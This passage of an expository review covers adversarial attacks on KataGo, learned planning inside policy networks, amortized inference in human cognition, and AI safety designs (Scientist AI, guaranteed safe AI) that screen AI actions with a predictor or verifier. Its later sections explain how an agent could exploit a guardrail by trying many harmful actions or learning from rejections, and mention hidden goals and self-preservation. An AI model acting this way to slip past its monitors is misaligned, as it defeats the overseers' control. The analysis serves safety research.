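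The rules determine whether the ring can escape, but the search can use them to settle the question only if it reaches the capture. Until then, it relies on the value network, which evaluates circular groups inaccurately. Searching more positions helps only gradually. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when searching ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

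People can copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to win. The adversary won a few games against two other programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without having trained against them.

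KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained the trap. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training, in each of which a new adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The other replaced the convolutional network that most Go programs use with a vision transformer, in case the blind spot came from the type of network.

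The table shows how often adversaries trained with the same method beat each system. The result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 positions comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research.

| System | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on trap positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
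| Practice on trap positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on trap positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on trap positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these adversaries used some variant of the circular trap. The variants look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against, but learning to avoid one did not protect KataGo against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An attack exploiting it won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well against longer searches.

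The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. One new adversary beat the network from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack also took little computation, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. Finding those attacks is hard, because the attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as the defences. The researchers suspect that self-play is a cause of the network's weaknesses, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet the positions it misjudges.

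Even a reader who knows the rules of Go perfectly needs knowledge of the value network, or experience of playing against KataGo, to predict that the program will lose its ring of stones.

### Planning inside a policy network

A network can also look ahead without any search program around it, as the Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* does. The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activations whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and revised some that were blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans became more accurate.

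To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations to represent a plan for the long route. Changes to the network's last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Similar changes based on random probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism in a similar agent. They report that 59 of the 96 channels they examined store planned movements, such as "a box on this square will go right". Repeatedly erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The weights between channels extend a planned path by one square in the direction of movement, so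 they contain part of a model of how actions change positions. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. The agent has a world model of a kind, but finding it took detailed study of the weights, and 21 channels remain unexplained.

Chess networks look ahead too. Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, normally combines a network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied its policy network alone on 22,500 difficult puzzles. They replaced the activations for one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. The square where the player's second move would land mattered far more than most. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers typically lowered the probability of the correct first move, for example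 from 50% to 13%. A probe could also predict the second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

An agent that combines such a network with explicit search may therefore contain two models of its environment. Correcting the explicit model doesn't change the one in the policy network, which still influences which actions the search tries.

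A network may not follow a plan that researchers find inside it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer of Leela's network into a choice of move. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles led to a forced checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working, but later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over sacrifices and attacks. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

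In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value network gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy network's choice. A search that tried both moves would therefore usually start with evidence for the correct one. But the policy network gives the correct move a low probability, so the search takes longer to try it.

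## Amortized inference and habit in human cognition

Psychologists have tested whether people reuse stored inferences instead of making new ones, and whether they rely on learned actions instead of planning. They teach participants a model of a situation and then check whether the participants' judgements and actions follow from it.

### Reusing an earlier inference

Many theories of reasoning assume that the brain has a general-purpose algorithm for answering any question about a probabilistic model. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, object that such algorithms have no memory, so answering the same question twice takes twice the computation. People need less effort the second time. Most find it very hard to make out the Dalmatian in one well-known picture, but once they have seen it, they recognize it at once on every later viewing.

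Gershman and Goodman propose that people store the results of inferences and combine them to answer new questions. This is a looser sense of "amortized" than the one used so far, because it requires only stored answers, not a trained inference network. An error in a stored answer can spread to every later answer built on it.

To test the idea, they asked people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general defects with probability 0.5. Any other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior does, and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal. In each of six questions, participants learned what some officers had done and were asked about another. In one, they judged a middle-ranking officer from the behaviour of two subordinates. In the target question, they judged the general from the behaviour of the same two subordinates and another middle-ranking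 officer.

Estimating whether the middle-ranking officer defected is a step towards estimating whether the general did. Suppose all three officers whose behaviour is known have defected. By Bayes' rule, the probability of defection is 0.845 for the middle-ranking officer, who commands the two subordinates, and 0.80 for the general. Someone who wrongly estimates 0.60 for the middle-ranking officer and reuses that number should estimate 0.73 for the general.

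Half of the 146 participants answered the simpler question before the target question, and half answered it afterwards. Gershman and Goodman used each person's answer to the simpler question to calculate an answer to the target, then compared it with the answer that person actually gave. The correlation was 0.28 when the simpler question came first and −0.11 when it came later. A gap that large between two groups of 73 would occur by chance about one time in 50. There was no correlation in either order for a control question that had the same structure as the target but for which none of the other questions provided a step towards the answer.

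In a separate experiment, people answered as quickly as they could. Those who had already seen the simpler question were faster on the target question, relative to the control question, than those who had not. Both results are consistent with reuse, but the effects are small. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's answers.

### Biases that carry over

If people reuse answers, biasing their answer to one question should also bias their answer to the next. In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) asked 84 people to imagine a photograph containing, say, a table, and to estimate the probability that it also contained an object beginning with C. Some versions of the question listed typical examples (a chair, a computer, a curtain) before adding "or any other object beginning with C", while others listed odd ones (a cannon, a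 cow, a canoe). Typical examples raised the estimates and odd ones lowered them, even though all the versions asked for the same probability.

Everyone then estimated the probability that an object's name began with C or R, without being given any examples. Those who had read the odd examples earlier again gave lower estimates. Typical examples had no reliable effect on this later estimate, but they did when the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new participants.

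The repeat also included later questions for which the earlier answer was not reusable, such as "T or R" after a question about C. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.41 when the earlier one was reusable and 0.15 when it was not. On some trials, people had to remember a string of digits while answering the later question. They remembered the digits better when they could reuse their earlier answer, as one would expect if reuse saves effort.

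People could store either the examples they thought of or only the resulting probability. Dasgupta and colleagues simulated both possibilities. If people store examples, distracting them during the earlier question should weaken the carry-over, because they think of fewer examples to pass on. If they store only the probability, distraction should strengthen the carry-over, because a hasty estimate is more biased. The carry-over was larger with distraction during the earlier question (0.8 standard deviations) than during the later one (0.56), which favours a stored probability. But the researchers report no direct test of that difference, and some of their other effects are significant only in one-sided tests.

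### Learning to infer with limited capacity

An inference network is closer to the proposal that people learn from experience how to turn evidence into beliefs. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes a 2020 study in which Dasgupta and colleagues trained a neural network on many inference problems while restricting its size. With a single hidden unit, the network showed several human biases, including conservatism (giving new evidence too little weight) and base-rate neglect (giving the prior too little weight).

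A formula that psychologists fit to people's answers separates the two biases:

log odds of the answer = α · log likelihood ratio + β · log prior odds.

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. For the fault detector after a high reading, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 and the prior odds are 1 to 99.

| | α | β | Fault probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 0.154 |
| Conservatism | 0.5 | 1 | 0.041 |
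| Base-rate neglect | 1 | 0.5 | 0.644 |

An operator with the bias in the bottom row would shut the machine down even after correctly stating the prior and the sensor's error rates.

Experimenters often measure these weights by telling people the contents of two urns and the probability of choosing each, drawing a marble and asking which urn it came from. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* reports a meta-analysis of such experiments in which both weights were below 1, though the weight on the prior was close to 1. According to *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, however, people may underweight the prior, the evidence or both.

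Limited capacity can explain why the direction of the error varies. Suppose half of all machines are faulty. A good sensor reads high for 90% of faulty machines and 10% of sound ones, while a poor sensor reads high for 60% of faulty machines and 40% of sound ones. After a high reading, the correct fault probability is 0.90 with the good sensor and 0.60 with the poor one. A network too small to distinguish the sensors must return the same number for both, so its estimate will be too low for the good sensor, too high for the poor one, or both. Training moves that number towards the correct probability for the more common sensor.

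| Training problems | Network's answer | Good sensor (correct: 0.90) | Poor sensor (correct: 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% with poor sensors | 0.63 | Strong underreaction | Slight overreaction |
| 90% with good sensors | 0.87 | Slight underreaction | Strong overreaction |

Someone who has mostly seen weak evidence would therefore underreact to strong evidence, and someone used to strong evidence would overreact when it is weak. The account can be tested by changing the mix of practice problems, which should change the bias.

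The textbook explains conservatism differently. It assumes a penalty for changing one's beliefs, and the penalty grows with the KL divergence from the prior. The best trade-off between accuracy and this penalty is to apply Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to the power 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty. With λ = 1, this gives the 0.041 in the table. The rule needs no learned shortcut, but it always leaves the prior at full weight, so it cannot explain base-rate neglect.

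### Few samples, anchors and simple rules

People could also show biases while computing every answer afresh, if they approximate the posterior with only a few samples. When people estimate the year of Beethoven's birth after thinking about an unrelated number, their answers are too close to that number. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* explains this anchoring effect as a Markov chain that starts at the irrelevant number and stops too soon. Using few samples can also explain why people give a higher total probability when an event is split into named examples, since naming an example ensures that it enters the sample. In one study, people put the probability of dying from natural causes at 0.58, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 0.73.

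Sampling alone does not explain why a bias passes from one question to the next, since each new set of samples is drawn independently of the last. Anchoring could explain it if people start from their previous answer. But in the officer experiment, half the participants answered the control question immediately after the simpler one, and their answers to the two showed no correlation. Dasgupta and colleagues add that merely starting from the old answer would not make the new question easier, whereas their participants had more attention left for the digits. Sampling and reuse are compatible. Gershman and Goodman reproduced their correlations in a simulation that estimates each probability from samples and stores the estimate.

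Sampling does not explain every judgement. *The Bayesian Sampler*, which explains inconsistent probability judgements by sampling, acknowledges that people may reason about coins and dice directly rather than by sampling. Other researchers found that when asked about identical events, such as the probability of water given H₂O, people almost always give extreme answers, which the sampling model does not normally predict.

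Simple rules are another candidate, but evidence that people use them does not count against learned inference, because a simple rule may be what a small network learns. A mechanic with five gauges, for example, might consult only the most informative one, or count how many point to a fault. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* describes a network, limited in the number of bits needed to store it, that learned both rules without being given them. It relied on one cue when the ranking of the cues was known, and weighted them equally when only the direction of each cue was known.

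### Testing for habits

Reuse also saves time when people act. *Hysteresis in motor and language production* reports that people respond faster when they repeat the hand or sentence type they just used than when they switch. A habit also stores the choice of action itself, as a policy network does.

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action still depends on its expected result. *Can the Brain Strategically Go on Automatic Pilot?* describes the procedure:

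1. The participant learns a response that earns a reward.
2. The experimenter makes the reward worthless, for example by letting a rat eat its fill of the food.
3. The participant can respond again, but no reward follows.

Withholding the reward matters because otherwise the participant could learn from the test that the response is no longer worth making. An animal that uses a model of what the lever does will press it less, while one acting from habit will keep pressing, just as the shutdown policy kept the machine running after engineers had changed the reward.

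In *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues note that numerous studies have produced habits in healthy rats simply by overtraining them, but report five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally in people. Distraction may reveal habits that people otherwise suppress. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits* (2022), van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues gave half their participants a memory task during the test. These participants more often failed to withhold responses to signals for rewards that had lost their value.

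### The two-step task

Devaluation tests usually classify an action as either goal-directed or habitual. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that can measure a mixture of the two. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols. One leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen otherwise, and the other does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, whose probabilities of paying money drift slowly, so people have to keep learning.

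Trials with an unlikely transition distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose the "pink" symbol leads to the blue screen, which happens with probability 0.3, and the choice there wins money. A model-free learner, which repeats whatever led to reward, becomes more likely to choose the "pink" symbol again. A model-based learner uses the transition probabilities. If the win raises its estimated value of the blue screen by 0.20, the "pink" symbol gains 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 and the "blue" symbol gains 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14, so the learner becomes more likely to switch to the "blue" symbol.

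| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Likely screen, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Likely screen, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Unlikely screen, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Unlikely screen, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people for 201 trials each, and the group's choices showed both patterns. They then fitted a model in which each symbol's value is a weighted average of the model-based and model-free estimates. The median weight on the model-based estimate was 39%, and the middle half of participants fell between 29% and 59%. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free learning, also reflected model-based predictions. Daw and colleagues conclude that the brain may not contain a separate model-free learner.

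### Habit or a different model?

Later work disputes what the 61% measures. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave participants more detailed instructions and found that their choices were mainly model-based, with little if any simple model-free influence. An earlier version of the project, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), used two cover stories, about magic carpets and spaceships, to explain the unlikely transitions to participants.

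Hare and Feher da Silva also show that people who plan with a wrong model can look like a mixture of the two learners. For example, if the "pink" symbol leads to the blue screen, which is unlikely, someone might think the symbols have swapped screens. After winning there, they would choose "pink" again to return to blue. This looks like habit, but the person is planning with a model that differs from the one in the instructions.

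Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see planning in model-free behavior. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare show that small changes to the task can make purely model-free agents produce the pattern usually taken as evidence of planning.

The mixture may also depend on how much planning is rewarded. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan, and analyses data from a newer version that rewards planning more. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) report in *When models matter* that the demands of the environment guide which kind of control people use. The 39% therefore describes 17 people under one set of instructions and incentives, not a fixed property of human minds.

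The instructions do not fully predict these choices, whether they come from habit or from a misunderstood task. More generally, a person's stated model of a situation is an incomplete guide to their judgements and actions. The same may be true of an artificial system that copies the brain's combination of a generative model and learned shortcuts. The human data do not show how far such a system's behaviour would depart from its model, because that depends on its training and on how often it uses the model.

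## AI safety proposals that pair a readable world model with neural inference

A monitor can check a policy's actions against a world model without anyone knowing how the policy chooses them. One could do this for the old shutdown policy, and two AI safety proposals apply the same idea to much more capable systems. In Scientist AI, proposed by the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, neural networks estimate the probability that an action will cause harm. In guaranteed safe AI, a verifier checks actions against a world model and a safety specification.

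### How Scientist AI developed

The design grew out of a criticism of language models in Bengio and Hu's *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, which objects that a single network contains both the model's knowledge of the world and its method of answering questions. The knowledge should be compact, because a large network can overfit limited data. But exact inference is intractable even with modest knowledge, so a large network is needed to answer questions well. Go, for example, has only a few rules, but playing it at champion level takes a very large network. Bengio and Hu propose separating a compact world model from a large amortized inference machine. The inference machine would learn by querying the world model, which can supply unlimited practice questions.

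A later blog post, Bengio's *AI Scientists*, turned this into a safety proposal with two networks. The "AI Scientist" generates theories with probabilities close to their posterior given the data. The "AI Agent" learns from the AI Scientist alone and answers questions by approximating an average over theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) P(answer | question, theory).

For example, the plant's data, including a new high reading from one machine, might leave two theories. The first, with probability 0.8, is that one machine in 100 is faulty. The second, with probability 0.2, is that one in ten is. The machine with the high reading has a fault probability of 0.154 under the first theory and 0.667 under the second, so the weighted average is 0.256. If the plant stops machines whenever the fault probability exceeds 0.2, a system that relies only on the more probable theory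 will leave this machine running. Bengio worries that current AI systems may implicitly rely on one theory like this. He proposes that the network reject any action whose probability of major harm exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by people.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) kept both the world model and the neural inference, called the combined system Scientist AI, and required both parts to represent uncertainty explicitly. They argue that training AI to imitate or please people can give it goals that nobody chose, such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would explain people's behaviour instead of imitating it. They propose using it to speed up research, check the actions of other AI systems, and help build more capable AI safely.

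Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Two LawZero documents describe the current design: a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, *The Scientist AI*, and a formal paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

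| Version | Part that proposes explanations | Part that answers questions |
|---|---|---|
| Early blog post | AI Scientist | AI Agent |
| 2025 paper | World model that generates theories | Inference machine |
| 2026 overview | Generator | Estimator |
| 2026 paper | Explainer | Predictor |

The component that people have to trust has changed from the theory generator to the estimator. Bengio's blog post called the theory generator the safest kind of AI and had the other network learn from it. The 2026 overview allows the generator to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because a neutral estimator evaluates them. The world model is now mostly implicit in the estimator, and the generator's statements reveal readable fragments of it. A reader can therefore inspect the explanation of a particular answer, but there is no complete model to read in advance.

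### How the 2026 design answers a question

The training data go through a step called contextualization, which separates facts from claims. Direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven theorems enter as facts. If an operator writes in a log that machine 7 is faulty, the only fact recorded is that the operator wrote this on a certain date. Whether machine 7 is faulty becomes a latent variable, named by the sentence "Machine 7 is faulty". The Explainer must always include a claim's truth among the possible explanations for why someone made it. Another explanation might be that the operator felt a hot casing.

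The Predictor is a neural network, trained from random weights, that takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability Q(y | x). It can answer directly or with help from the Explainer, a learned proposal network. In the weather example, suppose the question is whether a machine with a high reading is faulty, and the Explainer proposes the statement "Today is hot". An accurate Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.557. It puts the probability of a fault at 0.028 if the day is hot and 0.313 if it is not, which gives a weighted average of 0.154. The real system would estimate such averages by sampling.

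Ordinary code, called the scaffold, releases or withholds the answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the log odds of harm, compared with withholding it. If the probability of harm is 0.05 with the answer and 0.01 without it, the increase is 1.65, so a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. The same test can screen actions proposed by another AI system.

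Importance sampling scores DINGO's proposals with a waveform model that exists independently of the network. In Scientist AI, by contrast, the Predictor supplies every probability, so its errors pass into the answer, as those of a neural likelihood do. The explanation shows which statements entered the calculation, but the probabilities come from network weights that nobody can read.

### What is meant to keep the Predictor honest

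The main safeguard is the training loss, which Bengio and colleagues require to be zero only when the Predictor gives the exact posterior for every query. Such a loss penalizes inconsistent answers. If the Predictor directly gave a fault a probability of 0.60 but its answers about the weather implied 0.154, at least one of its answers would be wrong. But as with self-consistency losses, answers can agree with each other and still be wrong, so training also needs evidence about real machines.

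Another safeguard is to test whether a Predictor is cautious, meaning that it avoids very confident answers when the posterior probability doesn't justify them. At a tolerance of 0.1, a Predictor fails if it returns less than 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1, or more than 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. After a high reading, the posterior is 0.154, so an answer of 0.04 would fail. The familiar wrong answer of 0.60 would pass because it is between 0.05 and 0.95.

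The 2026 paper proves that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough computation, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive. Bengio's early post had presented this convergence as guaranteed with larger networks and longer training.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio explains how this applies to uncertain events. Nobody can be certain today whether "the machine will break down tomorrow" is true, but "the posterior probability of a breakdown is between 0.1 and 0.2" is already true or false, so the Predictor can learn to be confident about it. Bengio expects that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor might not reveal everything it has learned but would not confidently assert falsehoods.

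The design also forbids training on the effects of predictions, a rule called consequence invariance. If engineers kept whichever version of a fault predictor led to the fewest breakdowns, they would favour one that exaggerated faults, because its warnings would lead operators to stop more machines. Under the rule, engineers may compare versions only on fixed data. They can add later outcomes to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

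Predictions can change what they predict. For example, a machine might have a 0.7 probability of breaking down, which servicing would lower to 0.1. If the operator services it whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5, any forecast above 0.5 makes the true probability 0.1 and any other forecast leaves it at 0.7, so no released forecast can be correct. During training, LawZero therefore plans to ask the system only what would happen if it gave a specified answer. The scaffold would choose which forecast to release, using explicit rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues note that ensuring accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

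### The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that deliberately steers events towards harm. To do so, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They group possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove, under stated conditions, that

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

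R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C bounds the factor by which training can increase that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number for a real system.

Bengio uses Go in his talk to illustrate why R should be small. If one move in 100 is good enough at each of 100 turns, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs still learn to win because training rewards winning, so the rarity of dangerous Predictors is reassuring only if C is also small. Consequence invariance removes any direct reward for harmful effects, and Bengio and colleagues argue that accidental enrichment should be limited.

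The bound applies only to coordinated failures. It does not cover misuse, queries designed to fool the Predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI in 2024. In their proposal, a world model describes the effects of actions, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier uses the model to check whether an action meets the specification. The network that produces the actions can remain a black box.

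In the machine-loading example, a specification might limit the probability of a breakdown to 0.05 per hour. An accurate world model gives 0.02 at a load of 80% and 0.10 at 100%, so the verifier approves 80% and rejects 100%, regardless of which network proposed them. If the network never proposes the most profitable safe load, the plant earns less than it could but stays within the limit. In importance sampling, by contrast, the answer can be wrong if there is an explanation that the network never proposes.

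The verifier must still account for everything an approved action might lead to. A mathematical proof can cover every outcome in the model, including rare accidents that sampling would miss.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares quantitative risk bounds to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It says formal verification provides a complete guarantee if its assumptions hold, and suggests applying it to AI-written code and to the measures that contain AI systems. But it says current models and methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems.

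Later work shows that the world model remains a research problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that can be formally analyzed. It cites separate advances, such as learning simplified models with measurable error, and presents their combination as a vision. A verifier could add the measured error to the model's estimate as a margin. If the model gives a breakdown probability of 0.02 and its error is at most 0.02, the true probability is at most 0.04, which meets the limit. However, a margin established at loads of 60% and 80% might not hold at 100%.

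Scientist AI is also unfinished. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

### Rare questions and agents that search for errors

Scientist AI's convergence assumption covers nearly all queries, weighted by how often they arise. As the 2026 paper acknowledges, this allows large errors on rare queries. A guardrail that is badly wrong on one query in 10,000 makes 100 such errors per million queries. Those errors might concern unprecedented actions, for which the training data offer little guidance and mistakes could do the most harm. The network in the diffusion example likewise performed far worse on an unusual observation than on ordinary ones.

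Even if the guardrail rarely makes mistakes, an agent can find them by trying many actions. If each harmful action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly approved, an agent that tries 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learns from rejections could need far fewer attempts, much as the adversary learned to exploit KataGo's blind spot.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can use wide safety margins and abstain when it is uncertain. This helps when the Predictor's uncertainty reflects its errors, but a confidently wrong answer triggers neither safeguard. Their argument about coordinated failures does not cover a single severe mistake. When asked about other agents after his talk, Bengio said developers must also design them not to exploit the guardrail, and that he had plans for this.

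### What a sentence means to the network

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth complains that a model's calculations don't depend on its labels. Natural-language variables partly address this, because the Predictor takes the words themselves as input, so replacing "fault" with "phase of the moon" would change its answer. But the network could still misinterpret a sentence. It might treat "Machine 7 is faulty" as "a careful operator would report a fault". The two agree when operators notice the fault but differ when they miss it, which is when a guardrail would be most useful.

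AI safety researchers use the term eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for the general problem of getting a model to report what it has learned about the world, even where people cannot check. Bengio and colleagues argue that a variable should take on its intended meaning because that meaning explains more observations. A real fault can account for vibration readings, repair bills and the reports of several operators at once. If the variable stood only for what operators would report, the readings and bills would need separate explanations. Bengio and colleagues also expect a statement's use in many contexts, including paraphrases, translations and contradictions, to determine its meaning.

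They describe these as modelling premises that need testing, and they do not claim to have solved ELK. A network may represent some things that cannot be put into words. In his talk, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of latent variables would drift, and he suggested checking them against how an ordinary language model uses the same words. That test could reveal a departure from common usage, but it would help less with a fault that people overlook, since language models learn largely from what people write.

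### Distilling slow inference

A commenter on Wentworth's post defended systems with separate parts, such as a generative model, an inference algorithm and a planner, each trained for its own purpose. If most of the computation goes into inference and planning, the world model can be smaller and use simpler concepts than a single network with the same performance. However, these systems are slower. Engineers can distil the slow process by training a faster network to reproduce its results, but the commenter warned that this would probably recover only part of the lost speed and would bring back some alignment problems.

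A distilled network can agree with the slow process on every training question and follow a different rule elsewhere, as the shutdown policy did when it kept the machine running after engineers changed the prior. If the network has learned goals of its own, reading the world model will not reveal them.

This objection applies directly to Bengio's early design, in which the question-answering network learned entirely from the theory generator. It also applies to the Predictor's direct answers in the 2026 version. For important questions, the system can use a slower route through explicit statements, which reveals more of the reasoning but still depends on the Predictor's probabilities. Bengio and colleagues reply that hidden goals would have to appear in the explanations or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalizes. The reply is strongest for goals that affect many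 answers, because a goal that changed very few would add little to the average loss.

### A check against the wrong model

The earlier load model gave a breakdown probability of 0.03 at 100% load, instead of 0.10. With that model and a limit of 0.05, even a perfect verifier would approve running at 100% load. The proof would be valid for the model, but the model does not match the real machine.

Scientist AI might avoid this mistake because it averages over theories. If the data support 0.03 and 0.10 equally, the average is 0.065 and the guardrail blocks the action. Averaging does not help if the posterior gives too little weight to the theory that predicts the greater danger. The 2026 paper defines safety relative to the posterior and does not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognize the hazards.

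*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that passive observation cannot reveal which causal theory is right, so a system that never acts will understand the world poorly. Commenters replied that causes generally precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The poster answered that a system relying on those descriptions would only index human knowledge. A better reply, from Bengio's early post, is that the data include experiments people have performed. These can distinguish many theories, and the system should remain uncertain about the rest. But that uncertainty will make it cautious about new actions, including some harmless ones.

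The forum post also raises two practical concerns. The first is that Scientist AI, if asked how to cure cancer, might recommend building a dangerous agent. LawZero's guardrail is meant to assess the harm from releasing an answer, so it could block this recommendation if the Predictor identified the danger. The second is that laboratories whose systems explore the world will stay ahead. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training data preserve everything needed for a language model's next-word predictions, but they have not yet shown that a trained system matches a language model.

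### What people would have to trust

| | Scientist AI as a guardrail | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of actions | Can be opaque, but may exploit the Predictor's errors | Can be opaque, but may exploit the world model's errors |
| World model | Mostly implicit in the Predictor's weights | Explicit enough for formal analysis |
| Meaning of "harm" | A sentence, as the Predictor interprets it | A formal specification |
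| Checking | The Predictor's estimate of the posterior | The verifier's proof or risk bound |

In guaranteed safe AI, people can check the proof without trusting the network that proposed the action. They must still trust that the world model describes reality and that the specification describes what people want. Justifying that trust is feasible for a machine with known loads, but much harder for an action that affects a whole society. The forum post expresses doubt that anyone can build a formal language that maps onto reality at all.

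Scientist AI learns from text and data, so no one has to write such a description. But people must trust the training process, the Predictor's accuracy on unusual questions and its interpretation of words. Scientist AI could apply to more situations than the other proposal, but reading its explanations gives less assurance than checking a proof.

*AI Safety* (2026) combines Scientist AI with independent verification and other controls that are at least partly independent of the Predictor. If each of two checks misses one harmful action in 1,000 and their errors are independent, together they miss one in a million. If both rely on the same mistaken world model, they may miss the same actions, and the combined rate can remain one in 1,000.
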